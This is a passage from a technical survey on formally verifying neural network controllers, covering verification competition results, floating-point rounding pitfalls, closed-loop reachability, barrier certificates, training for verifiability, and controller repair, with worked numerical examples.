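α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, the largest network in the competition, some of which let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are roughly 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of their tasks remained open. Size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on the width of the box, the kinds of operation in the network, and the selection of tasks. The transformer benchmark leaves out tasks that a simple method could settle, and the certified-training benchmark deliberately includes tasks on which α,β-CROWN had run for 1,000 seconds without an answer.

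Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, for comparison. It searches for counterexamples by following the network's gradients, then tries to bound the output without any splitting. It solved 46% of the regular tasks. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982, so the more elaborate techniques are mainly needed for proofs.

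*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ranked tools and 16 regular benchmarks, so the event has grown in a year. α,β-CROWN won again. VGG16 moved from the extended track to the regular one, where each benchmark needs votes from at least half the participants. Because the benchmarks changed, comparing total scores from the two years doesn't measure progress.

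Verification is less advanced outside the competition. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and found that large and complex models were still a problem and that few studies had validated their methods in the real world.

### Wrong verdicts

Verifiers can have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for an incorrect one. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools were penalized in the regular track. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955 penalties, partly because of a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, nnenum had 58, and the other five had between 1 and 14. The winner's only penalty came on SoundnessBench, whose designers hide counterexamples that the usual searches rarely find. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples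 as well as wrong verdicts, so they are not error rates for proofs.

They can also miss errors. For most tasks nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a claimed proof is accepted unless another tool produces a counterexample. On the 200 transformer tasks, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at these networks, but it had ten penalties elsewhere. The benchmark's designers had also removed most tasks with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools.

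Benchmarks with known answers help reveal verification tools' mistakes. For example, Manino knew beforehand which of his 100 logical formulas can be true. CORA gave one incorrect answer on them and SuperSimple gave 14. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to use such known answers directly and, in the longer term, to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

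A verifier without bugs can still prove something false about the network as it runs on a computer, because the mathematics above uses real numbers and computers round. In the common 32-bit format, a number has about seven significant digits, and from 16,777,216 upwards the gap between neighbouring numbers is 2. Suppose one neuron adds 16,777,216 to its input x and the next layer subtracts it. In real arithmetic the result is x, so a verifier can prove that the output is at least 0.9 whenever x lies between 0.9 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum rounds to 16,777,216 and the output is 0.

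The order in which numbers are added can also change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1, 16,777,216 and −16,777,216 from left to right gives 0, but adding the last two first gives 1. Two chips or software libraries that add in different orders can therefore compute different outputs from the same weights and input.

Jia and Rinard, and separately Zombori and colleagues, showed that errors of this kind can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. Ordinary training rarely produces weights as extreme as those in the example, so the errors are usually tiny and matter only when a property holds by a very small margin. They are more worrying when the network comes from someone who might want to deceive the verifier.

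The verifier's own arithmetic has the same weakness. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. Reluplex measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations from the originals if the error exceeded one millionth. The researchers say this increases confidence but doesn't guarantee soundness.

Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the task's constraints by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another had its counterexample to the same property accepted. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the permitted box, and the organisers recompute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets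 its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof.

The new rule has not removed the contradiction. On an extended-track benchmark of 50 adaptive cruise control tasks, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 make 51, at least one task counts as both proved and refuted, probably because of a borderline case of this kind.

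One remedy is to round outwards, with the verifier rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up so that the true value stays between them. PyRAT's developers say it is sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. That claim may not cover all its recent verdicts, because PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor in the 2026 competition, though not in 2025. Outward rounding widens the bounds, so the verifier may need to do more splitting. PyRAT solved fewer tasks than α,β-CROWN, but the two tools differ in too many ways for this gap to show how much outward rounding affects performance.

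Proofs that a separate program can check would guard against errors in the verifier, but not against a chip that computes something other than the formula in the proof. To guard against that, engineers can prove the property with a margin larger than the worst rounding error on the deployed hardware, but they can't then prove properties that hold by less than the margin.

### One decision at a time

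Somebody also has to write the property, and the first attempt may not express what the designers want. The proof method correctly showed that 35 ACAS Xu networks violated property 2, but Katz and colleagues looked into the violations and concluded that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away.

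People can write properties for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Nobody can list the pixel values that show a pedestrian in a camera image, which is one reason image benchmarks use local robustness instead. A proof of local robustness shows that small changes to one image don't change the network's label, whether or not that label is correct.

The sentence classifiers pose a similar problem. Their designers turn each sentence into 30 numbers and draw a box around several paraphrases of it. Every point in the box should get the same label. But a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. A natural paraphrase may also lie outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

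Even a well-chosen property covers only a single decision. Property 3 excludes "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, but it allows any of the four turns. A network could satisfy it by advising weak left one second and weak right the next, so the turns cancel and the aircraft keeps flying towards the intruder. A network can therefore pass this check and still fail in the closed loop, as early ACAS Xu networks did.

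## What can be proved about a network and the machine it controls?

A collision between two aircraft results from many advisories in a row, so Bak and Tran studied whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They found that in some encounters, an aircraft that follows the networks' advice still comes too close to the intruder.

The paper lists one encounter second by second. A faster aircraft approaches from almost directly behind. When 16 seconds remain until the two lose their vertical separation, they are 4,208 feet apart and the network advises a weak right turn. It repeats this advice every second until, with 7 seconds left, it switches to a strong right turn. With 5 seconds left, the aircraft are 1,787 feet apart, 274 feet closer than a second earlier. At that rate they would be about 400 feet apart when they lose vertical separation,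 and anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. The listed headings show the advised aircraft making each turn immediately and exactly while the intruder flies straight, so a slow pilot or an erratic intruder can't explain the failure.

Bak and Tran's method starts from the collision states and works backwards, one step at a time, to find the states that could have led to them. To keep this manageable, it rounds the state to a grid. Teuber and colleagues object that this kind of rounding replaces the real system with a substitute. That would weaken a proof of safety, but anyone can check a counterexample by replaying it with the original networks.

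### Enclose the command, enclose the motion, repeat

Most tools for closed loops work forwards from a box that contains all permitted starting states. Such a tool first uses bound propagation to find a range that contains every command the network could give from anywhere in the box. The controller holds each command until its next update, so the tool then uses the plant's equations to compute a set that contains every state the plant can pass through in the meantime. The states at the end of this period form the starting set for the next round. The cruise control updates every tenth of a second, so 50 rounds cover its 5 seconds.

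These enclosures tend to grow, even when the true set of states shrinks. Take the plant next x = a·x + 0.1·u again, with commands between −1 and 1 and safe states |x| ≤ 1, but now let a = 1.05. Any deviation then grows by 5% per step unless the controller acts. The controller is a network with two neurons:

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

This always equals −x. The closed loop is therefore next x = 1.05x − 0.1x = 0.95x, and every deviation dies away.

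Suppose x starts between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives the same range for u. If the tool then treats x and u as independent, its upper bound on the next x is 1.05·0.5 + 0.1·0.5 = 0.575. This bound combines x = 0.5 with u = 0.5, but the network outputs −0.5 when x = 0.5. The enclosure grows by 15% at every step and passes 1 at the fifth, by which point the true range has shrunk to between −0.39 and 0.39. The tool therefore returns "unknown" even though the loop is safe.

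Keeping x as a symbol through the plant as well as the network solves this problem. Li and colleagues do this by writing the network and the plant's equations as one calculation, which α,β-CROWN then bounds as a whole. In the example, linear bounds of the kind it uses can give the exact largest value after one step, 0.475.

When the state has several variables, the shape of the enclosure adds more slack. For example, a plant might rotate its state by 45 degrees at each step, much as a swinging pendulum does in a plot of position against speed. A square turned by 45 degrees fits only into an upright square at least 1.41 times as wide. If the tool stores upright squares, after eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the enclosure is 16 times as wide.

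Tools limit this growth by using more flexible shapes, such as curved sets described by polynomials. They can also split the starting states and follow each part separately, which takes time. In one benchmark from the yearly competition for these tools, a simulated quadrotor must climb to a set altitude. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes to complete the proof, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach proved the result only for a starting box a hundredth as wide in each direction, although simulations suggested that the controller was correct everywhere.

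Better engineering can't remove the problem entirely, because analysing hybrid systems is undecidable in general, as Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) point out in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*. A hybrid system mixes continuous motion with sudden changes, as a machine does when its controller switches commands. No program can determine for every hybrid system, in finite time, whether it can reach an unsafe state. A sound tool that always stops must therefore sometimes return "unknown". Particular systems can still be easy to analyse, and limiting the time horizon makes many more of them manageable.

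### The state of the tools

In the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered the same 12 benchmarks with these four tools and a fifth, NNV. Sasaki and colleagues report that the four returning tools' verdicts were essentially unchanged from the year before. The most notable progress was in speed. JuliaReach's time for a proof about a double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rewrote some libraries.

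The networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Verifiers can handle far larger networks in isolation, but they then prove a property of only one decision, often for a tiny box of inputs. In a closed loop, looseness in the bounds on each decision carries into the bounds on the next.

The cart-pole benchmark shows how the number of decisions affects a proof. A network moves a cart to balance a pole, and after 8 seconds the pole must stay almost perfectly upright and still. The network updates its command every 0.02 seconds, so a proof for the full 10 seconds must cover 500 updates, ten times as many as for the cruise control. CORA was the only tool that succeeded, and only after its developers cut the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original size, which left less than 3% of the original starting region by volume.

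No tool has proved the full spacecraft-docking benchmark, which went unsolved for another year. Its plant and controller are fairly simple, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification. The craft's speed limit is 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 metres per second for every metre between it and its target, so the limit changes with the craft's position. The limit also involves square roots of sums of squares, and no other benchmark in the competition has a specification like this.

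Some benchmarks have unsafe controllers. For example, JuliaReach showed that the network controlling a simple model of an aeroplane breaks its specification within seven updates from one corner of the starting box. An ordinary simulation would almost be enough to show this, but simulations make small numerical errors. CORA and JuliaReach therefore compute a narrow enclosure around the failing run, which makes the refutation as rigorous as a proof.

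### One network, two verdicts

In the single-pendulum benchmark, the verification result depends on how the model connects the network to the plant. The pendulum starts tilted 1.0 to 1.175 radians from upright, and its tilt must stay between 0 and 1 radians from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. The network gives a new command every 0.05 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach modelled these updates and proved that the controller meets the requirement.

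The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a network that reacts continuously. With that change, the same network fails because, from the upper corner of the starting box, the pendulum is still tilted too far at half a second. The faster reaction may make things worse because a held command is based on a slightly earlier moment, when the tilt was larger, and so pushes a little harder. The relevant verdict is the one for the way the controller will actually run. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had reported a similar disagreement on a second benchmark, the attitude control of a rigid body. In the 2026 report, immrax proved this benchmark safe according to the text, but the results table marks it as violated.

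In the VerticalCAS benchmark, the uncertain part of the model is how forcefully the pilot follows advice. VerticalCAS is the counterpart of ACAS Xu for climbing and descending, and here nine small networks issue the advice once a second. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is descending. At every one-second check for the next ten seconds, the two must be more than 100 feet apart in height.

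If the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, the networks are safe with a pilot who always chooses the middle response and unsafe with one who always chooses the worst. A short calculation shows that the two responses can differ by only a few feet of separation. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and the networks immediately advise against descending. The pilot may then pull up with between a quarter and a third of the acceleration of gravity. The middle value, about 9.4 feet per second squared, keeps the aircraft at least 102 feet away at every check. With the gentlest, about 8 feet per second squared, the gap falls below 98 feet at the third check.

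Both pilots stay safe at a starting descent of 19.5 feet per second, and neither does at 25.5. The original specification requires safety for every choice the pilot could make, so a proof for the middle response alone does not satisfy it. Even always choosing the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer may not be the worst case, because a different mix of responses could change the networks' later advice.

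### Proofs for unlimited time

Forward reachability normally covers a fixed number of steps, but an invariant can cover infinitely many by checking only one. If every state in the set leads to a state in the set after one step, a loop that starts there never leaves.

For the plant with a = 1.05, the safe set is invariant if −1 ≤ 1.05x + 0.1u ≤ 1 for every x from −1 to 1. Solving for u gives

−10 − 10.5x ≤ u ≤ 10 − 10.5x for every x from −1 to 1

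This condition constrains only the network, and the plant enters it only through the numbers 10 and 10.5, so a verifier for isolated networks can check it. The condition is also mild. Because u always lies between −1 and 1, every command is allowed when |x| is at most 0.857. At x = 1, the command must be −0.5 or lower. The two-neuron network outputs −1 there and satisfies the condition everywhere else too, which proves the loop safe for unlimited time, whereas interval arithmetic could not prove it safe for even five steps.

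If a = 1.12, even the strongest correction at x = 1 gives 1.12 − 0.1 = 1.02, which is outside the safe set. No controller, however it was made, can keep the plant safe from every safe start, so no verifier can prove that one does.

A controller can still keep x in a smaller set. The strongest correction offsets the growth as long as 0.12·|x| is at most 0.1, or |x| is at most 0.833. Outside that range, the plant may look safe for some time. From x = 0.9 with u fixed at −1, x rises to 0.908, then 0.917, and passes 1 at the ninth step, so an eight-step test would miss the failure. The engineer therefore has to find an invariant inside the safe set that excludes the states from which the controller can no longer keep x safe.

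A barrier certificate extends this idea to continuous motion and to sets of other shapes. It is a function h of the state that is negative at every unsafe state and at least zero at every permitted start. Li and colleagues give the condition as

rate of change of h(x) ≥ −α·h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0

for some positive constant α. The rate is the one that results when the network controls the plant. At the edge of the set, h is zero and the condition doesn't let it fall, so the state can't cross. Further inside, h may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero.

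If one step of the plant lasts a tenth of a second, its continuous counterpart for a = 1.05 is

rate of change of x = 0.5x + u

With u = −x, x changes at the rate −0.5x. The function h(x) = 1 − x² is at least zero exactly when |x| is at most 1. Its rate of change is −2x·(−0.5x) = x², which is never negative, so h never falls and the condition holds.

α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes of inputs, while the set where h is at least zero usually has a curved edge. Li and colleagues get around this by checking a surrounding box and asking the tool to show that, at each point, either h is negative or the condition on its rate holds. A failed check doesn't mean that the loop is unsafe, because another h might work.

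Researchers first have to find h, and they often train a second network to serve as h and then try to verify it. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues wrote that nobody had verified such certificates in continuous time for anything beyond simple linear controllers. Two years later, Li and colleagues reported that bounding many small boxes at once on graphics processors scales much better than the older solvers, but their example of a continuous-time stability proof, which needs a similar certificate, has only two state variables.

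### Borrowing a proof from control theory

For some machines, control theorists have already proved invariants. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, reuses these proofs. It starts from a control envelope, which lists the safe commands in each state without choosing one. The pair of inequalities for a = 1.05 is an envelope for the one-line plant.

Their running example is a car that approaches another car driving at constant speed. A simple envelope for it needs only school physics. Let p be the gap, w the closing speed, B the strongest braking and T the time between updates. The car can still avoid a collision as long as p is greater than w²/(2B), the distance it needs to shed its closing speed, and this condition describes the invariant. The envelope permits a command that changes the closing speed at rate c if the car could still brake in time at the next update:

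p − w·T − c·T²/2 > (w + c·T)²/(2B)

Suppose the car closes at 20 metres per second, can brake at 8 metres per second squared and updates every 0.1 seconds. Coasting (c = 0) then requires a gap of more than 2 + 25 = 27 metres. The envelope therefore permits coasting at 30 metres, but at 26 metres the car must brake at about 4 metres per second squared or harder.

The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof that a controller staying within the envelope never causes a collision, however long the drive. VerSAILLE then derives the condition that, in every state of the invariant, the network must choose a command the envelope permits. If the network meets this condition, the proof applies to it as well.

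This condition contains squares, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' tool, N3V, therefore encloses the curves between straight pieces and passes the simplified problem to a standard verifier. Some counterexamples exist only because of the simplification, so the tool checks them against the exact formula. For the car, the analysis took 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network and how finely the tool approximated the curves.

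The result holds for unlimited time but assumes that the lead car never changes its speed. In the competition's cruise-control benchmark, the lead car brakes, but the proof covers only 5 seconds, so neither proof implies the other.

Teuber and colleagues also applied the method to a larger version of VerticalCAS, with a separate network for each previous advisory. They assumed the intruder was in level flight and excluded "clear of conflict" advisories. Of the eight networks they examined, the two used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six were unsafe, and N3V listed all their unsafe input regions, between 5,259 and 49,428 for each network. In one case, a pilot who was told to climb is then told to descend, and a near mid-air collision follows 6 seconds later.

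The two good results have limits. When the researchers let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for these networks too. In operation, a new advisory switches the system to a different network, so the system as a whole is unsafe. These networks, with 270 ReLU neurons each, were the largest the team had verified. Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time.

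### When the envelope has no room for error

A proof about an envelope assumes that the machine carries out the chosen command exactly. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* examines what happens when sensors, arithmetic or actuators introduce small errors. In its simplest example, a robot that can't reverse moves towards a wall and chooses its speed v once every T seconds. The envelope permits any speed with v·T no greater than the remaining distance, which is safe if there are no such errors.

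But if the robot has stopped at the wall and the motor adds a tiny forward speed, the robot hits the wall. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because the same error can push the robot forward at every step until it hits the wall. The envelope has to let the robot move backwards too, so that it can choose a speed that remains safe after the largest possible error.

The one-line plant has the same weakness at a = 1.1. At x = 1, only u = −1 keeps the plant in the safe set, and the slightest error in that command takes it outside. At a = 1.05, any command from −1 to −0.5 is safe there, so a controller that outputs −1 can tolerate an error of 0.5.

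Teuber, Lohar and Beckert describe the problem as a game in which one player, Demon, chooses the commands and an opponent, Angel, chooses the errors. The envelope is robust if Demon has a winning strategy from every permitted starting state. They found that the cruise-control envelope from the 2024 work was not robust because it relied on braking at exactly the maximum strength. They revised the envelope, proved it again, and verified a network with 256 ReLU neurons for errors of up to 1.0 in its acceleration command. The network check took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for exact arithmetic.

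Another program, Daisy, then produced a version of the network that uses a chip's limited-precision arithmetic, with a guarantee that rounding never changes the output by more than 1.0. For this one controller, that accounts for the difference between real numbers and computer numbers. The error allowance must also cover all other errors, so if rounding used all of it, none would be left for an imprecise brake.

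The two safe VerticalCAS networks also passed with small errors allowed. Controllers like these choose from a short list of commands, so an error can change the output only by switching to a different command, which can happen near the boundary between two choices. The proof has to show that the other command would also be safe.

### Industrial control at CERN

Factories and laboratories face a similar choice of methods. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) reviews the options for the accelerator laboratory, where engineers are exploring neural networks for tasks such as steering particle beams and regulating cooling towers.

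Fink and colleagues conclude that no single method covers all these uses. Checking an isolated network scales best, but it ignores feedback. Step-by-step reachability includes feedback, but usually only for a limited time. Barrier functions can cover unlimited time, and the researchers find them attractive for continuous tasks such as regulating temperature, but finding a valid barrier function for a large network is still a research problem. They rate model checking lowest for scalability, because the number of possible states in a deep network and the computation needed for decimal arithmetic make it impractical.

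An earlier CERN study verified selected properties of a network for a cooling tower of the Large Hadron Collider. The network imitates a controller that plans ahead with a model of the tower. One question was whether the network could ever output a fan speed within a given range. To answer it, engineers can use a verifier to try to prove that every permitted input leads to a fan speed outside the range. A counterexample is an input that leads to a speed within the range.

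Such a check can show, without a model of the tower, that a network never uses part of the fan's capacity. To prove a requirement such as "the temperature must never go above 60 °C", the engineers also need to know how quickly the tower heats up and how much a given fan speed cools it.

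## Can a controller be trained to be easier to verify?

One benchmark in the yearly competition for closed-loop tools measures how training affects verification. A simulated robot starts near the point (3, 3) and must reach a small region around (0, 0) after 6 seconds without touching a square obstacle in between. Two networks of the same size, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, can steer it. Standard reinforcement learning produced the first network, which learned from one state at a time. The second learned from whole sets of states. Sasaki and colleagues report these times for a proof:

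| Tool | Standard network | Network trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s | 22.5 s |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result listed | 32.6 s |

CORA verified the second network about 180 times faster than the first, which it could prove safe only by repeatedly splitting the set of starting states. CROWN-Reach split that set into 640 pieces for the first network and 25 for the second. The tools use different methods, so the second network's advantage isn't specific to one of them. But the benchmark has only one network of each kind, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

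### Why training on sets helps

Ordinary training runs the network on single states and adjusts the weights based on the results. Set-based training puts a small box around each state, computes a set that contains every command the network could give for states in the box, and adjusts the weights based on the whole set.

This matters because two networks can behave identically and still differ in how easy they are to bound. For x between −1 and 1, both of these formulas equal −x:

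u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

u = ReLU(3 − 3x) − ReLU(3 − 2x)

Suppose x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives the first network's exact range, −0.5 to 0.5. For the second, it bounds the two neurons between 1.5 and 4.5 and between 2 and 4, so their difference could be anything from −2.5 to 2.5. Training on single states can't tell these networks apart, but training that penalises wide ranges favours the first. (A verifier that keeps x as a symbol can find the exact range for both, so what counts as easy also depends on the verifier.)

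Set-based training can also lower the controller's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. A controller with a small constant gives similar commands for neighbouring states, so a box of states leads to a narrow range of commands. For the plant next x = 1.05x + 0.1u with u = −x, interval arithmetic gave an enclosure that grew by 15% per step and passed 1 at the fifth step. With u = −0.6x and the same start within ±0.5, the enclosure grows by 11% per step and passes 1 at the seventh. The second controller is easier to bound, but it corrects deviations more slowly. After 20 steps, 82% of a deviation remains, compared with 36% under u = −x.

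Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, make the trade-off explicit. They train networks to minimise

ordinary loss + λ·log(1 + total width of the reachable boxes)

where the ordinary loss measures how badly the network does its job, and λ sets how much the size of the reachable sets matters. The program that computes the sets is differentiable, so training can work out how a small change to each weight would alter their width. Early in training the sets can be enormous, so Shen and Chou begin with a single step and gradually lengthen the horizon.

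They tested the method on 1,000 random starting sets, with a robot that pushes a T-shaped block and a quadrotor. The reachable sets became much tighter, and performance fell only slightly. But the benefit faded over time. When they followed the quadrotor's controller for five times as long as in the main test, the enclosure grew without limit in 42% of runs. Splitting the starting ranges of the quadrotor's three angles reduced this to 24%.

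### Training a controller with its certificate

A tight reachable set still covers only a limited time. Proving safety for unlimited time requires a certificate, such as a barrier function, which engineers can train together with the controller. The standard method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A program proposes a controller and a certificate, searches for a state where the certificate's condition fails, adds that state to the training data, retrains, and searches again.

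The one-line plant with a = 1.12 shows why both parts have to change. Commands again lie between −1 and 1, and the certificate is the claim that |x| never exceeds some number c.

1. The program proposes c = 1 and u = −x. The search finds x = 1, where, as before, even the strongest correction leaves x above 1. The certificate therefore has to shrink, say to c = 0.8.
2. The search finds x = 0.8, which leads to 0.896 − 0.08 = 0.816. This time a stronger controller helps, so the program changes it to u = −1.25x.
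3. The closed loop is now next x = 0.995x for every |x| up to 0.8. The search finds nothing, and a verifier can prove that there is nothing to find.

If the loop ends with such a proof, the result is as strong as any other proof of an invariant. It holds for the final controller on the given plant model, from every starting state the certificate covers, regardless of how the training went. Failing to find a counterexample is not enough to establish this.

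The loop may also never end. If the specification requires safety from x = 0.9, no controller and certificate can satisfy it, so the program will keep retraining. Even when a solution exists, retraining on one counterexample can create another elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) cites Boetius and colleagues (2023) for the point that fine-tuning a network on counterexamples is not guaranteed to terminate.

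Li and colleagues also note that the loop typically needs a specially designed starting point and may produce a network that is hard to verify. If loose bounds lead to the verdict "unknown", there is no counterexample to learn from.

Their remedy is certified training, which computes the loss directly from the verifier's bounds. The program divides the domain into boxes, and α,β-CROWN computes a lower bound in each box on the quantity that must be positive. If the bound is 0.1, the condition is proved for that box, which adds nothing to the loss. If it is −0.3, the box adds 0.3, and training adjusts the weights to raise the bound. The program splits boxes whose bounds stay negative, and it can still add counterexamples to the training data. For a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, the resulting model took a fifth as long to verify as one trained with CEGIS.

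The usual model of such a quadrotor has six state variables: two positions, a tilt and their rates of change. Shen and Chou computed enclosures of the reachable sets for a swarm of six quadrotors, with 72 state variables, in about 0.2 seconds. In the position variables, the enclosures were on average 1.37 times as wide as the sets found by sampling. But the run covers only two seconds of flight and involves no certificate, so it doesn't show that joint training works at that size.

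### Copying a network into a simpler controller

Another way to make verification easier is distillation, which replaces the trained network with a simpler controller that learns to imitate it. VIPER, an early method presented by Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama in 2018, distils a network into a decision tree. It first fits a tree to the network's recorded decisions. The tree then controls the plant, and its mistakes lead to states the network rarely visited. VIPER runs the network on those states to find what it would have done, adds these decisions to the data and fits a new tree. It gives more weight to states where a wrong decision would do more harm.

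A tree divides the states into regions, and in the simplest case it gives one fixed command in each. For the plant with a = 1.05, a tree that roughly copies u = −x might have three regions:

- If x is above 0.5, the command is −0.75.
- If x is below −0.5, the command is 0.75.
- Otherwise, the command is 0.

A two-line proof shows that the safe set is invariant. If x starts in the middle region, |x| is at most 1.05·0.5 = 0.525 after one step. If x starts between 0.5 and 1, the next x lies between 0.525 − 0.075 = 0.45 and 1.05 − 0.075 = 0.975, and the negative side is symmetric.

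The tree is a worse controller than the original, though. Under u = −x, every deviation shrinks toward zero. The tree does not correct a deviation of 0.1, which grows until it passes 0.5 and then stays between 0.45 and 0.525. More regions would bring the tree closer to the original, but each region adds a case to the proof.

The proof also covers only the tree. Suppose the original network wrongly gave the command +1 whenever x was between 0.98 and 0.99. If the recorded runs never entered that range, the tree would not reproduce the error, and its proof would still be correct. But the network would take x from 0.985 to 1.134, outside the safe set. An engineer who verifies the tree therefore has to install the tree instead of the network, and accept its performance.

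Kresse and colleagues avoid the copying step by training the controller directly with reinforcement learning. Their differentiable weightless controllers consist mainly of small lookup tables, each of which stores one output bit for each of the 64 combinations of six yes-or-no inputs. The first layer turns each measurement into yes-or-no answers, such as whether the speed is above a threshold. The thresholds divide the states into a finite number of cells, with one command per cell, so a verifier can look up the exact command instead of bounding the controller's output. Looseness comes only from the enclosures of the plant's motion. The controller also needs no floating-point multiplication, which removes a major source of rounding errors.

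On the spacecraft-docking task, three such circuits received rewards 1 to 3% lower than the competition's network. The rewards varied by about 2% between runs, so the true difference may be smaller or larger.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

A controller with finitely many cells can also be repaired by a procedure that is guaranteed to end. When verification fails, forbidding the command that led to the unsafe state is often too late a fix, because the mistake happened earlier. For example, a car closing at 20 metres per second with 10 metres to go can't brake in time.

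Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, therefore works backwards from the failure. It computes reachable boxes forwards until one can become unsafe, then tries other commands from that box. If none is safe, it goes back one step and looks for a command from which the loop can stay safe for two steps, then goes back another step and looks for one that allows three, and so on. It also records states from which no permitted command can prevent a failure, so it doesn't search them again.

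Repairs for different failures can conflict by requiring different commands in the same cell. ReachECO keeps all the safe options it found for each failure and passes them to a constraint solver, which looks for one command per cell that satisfies every requirement and stays close to the original controller. If the solver can't find one, ReachECO searches further back. It then repeats the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes could affect. The final repair is a small patch to the circuit that adds a correction in the chosen cells and leaves all other commands unchanged.

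Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO certifies is safe for the stated horizon. They also prove that the procedure ends, possibly with "unknown", if there are finitely many cells, commands and time steps and the solver always finds a joint repair when one exists. If the procedure tries every command, it finds a repair whenever the verifier's over-approximations can certify one. Kresse and colleagues call such an exhaustive search "largely aspirational" because there can be too many commands to try.

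In the cruise-control test, the lead car drove at constant speed. ReachECO repaired all five circuits and proved them safe for unlimited time. Performance also improved, with the average reward rising from 2,434 to 3,861. With gaps of up to 30 metres, verification and repair took an average of 163 seconds when ReachECO did not record hopeless states, 29 seconds when it did, and 3 seconds when it was given all of them at the start.

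ReachECO took 2 seconds to repair the controller for gaps of up to 100 metres when the hopeless states were known, and it changed 8% of the controller's behaviour by the paper's measure. Repeatedly fine-tuning the same kind of circuit on the verifier's counterexamples took 25 seconds and changed 97%. When the hopeless states were not known, ReachECO took 19 seconds and considered only full braking as a repair. A competing method that fine-tunes an ordinary network with the same limited information never produced a controller that was safe in every simulated run.

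A second test used a modified version of the navigation benchmark. The original circuit completed 1,000 simulated runs without a violation, but the verifier found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed verification. The simulated runs almost never visited some of those cells. The changes there may prevent rare accidents that the simulations missed, or they may only compensate for loose bounds, in which case ReachECO replaced commands that were already safe.

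In the longest test, docking, Kresse and colleagues used a larger starting region than the competition does and required the craft to stay safe until it docked, which took more than 850 steps instead of 40. ReachECO certified all three circuits in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no changes, and another needed changes in 5 cells. The third, which had been safe in only 76% of simulated runs, needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of its total. These systems have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider larger ones the most important remaining challenge. The proofs also cover only the circuits, not the competition's own docking network.

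## What can be guaranteed when nobody has the equations of the controlled system?

All the closed-loop proofs above used equations for the plant. For a chemical reactor, an old cooling tower or a patient, there may be no equations good enough to trust. The people verifying the controller may still have records of how the plant behaved, or be able to run experiments on it.

Records alone prove nothing about states that nobody recorded. Take the one-line plant with a = 1.05 and the controller u = −x, whose closed loop follows next x = 0.95x. Suppose the checkers don't know this. They divide the safe set, from −1 to 1, into 40 cells of width 0.05, start the plant at the centre of each cell and record where it is one step later. All 40 results fit next x = 0.95x. But they also fit

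next x = 0.95x + 2·cos²(20πx)

because this cosine is zero at every cell centre. A plant that follows the second rule and starts at x = 0, exactly on target, jumps to 2 in a single step. A finer grid would rule out this particular plant, but a faster cosine would fit the finer grid just as well. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination: a finite set of observations never singles out one law.

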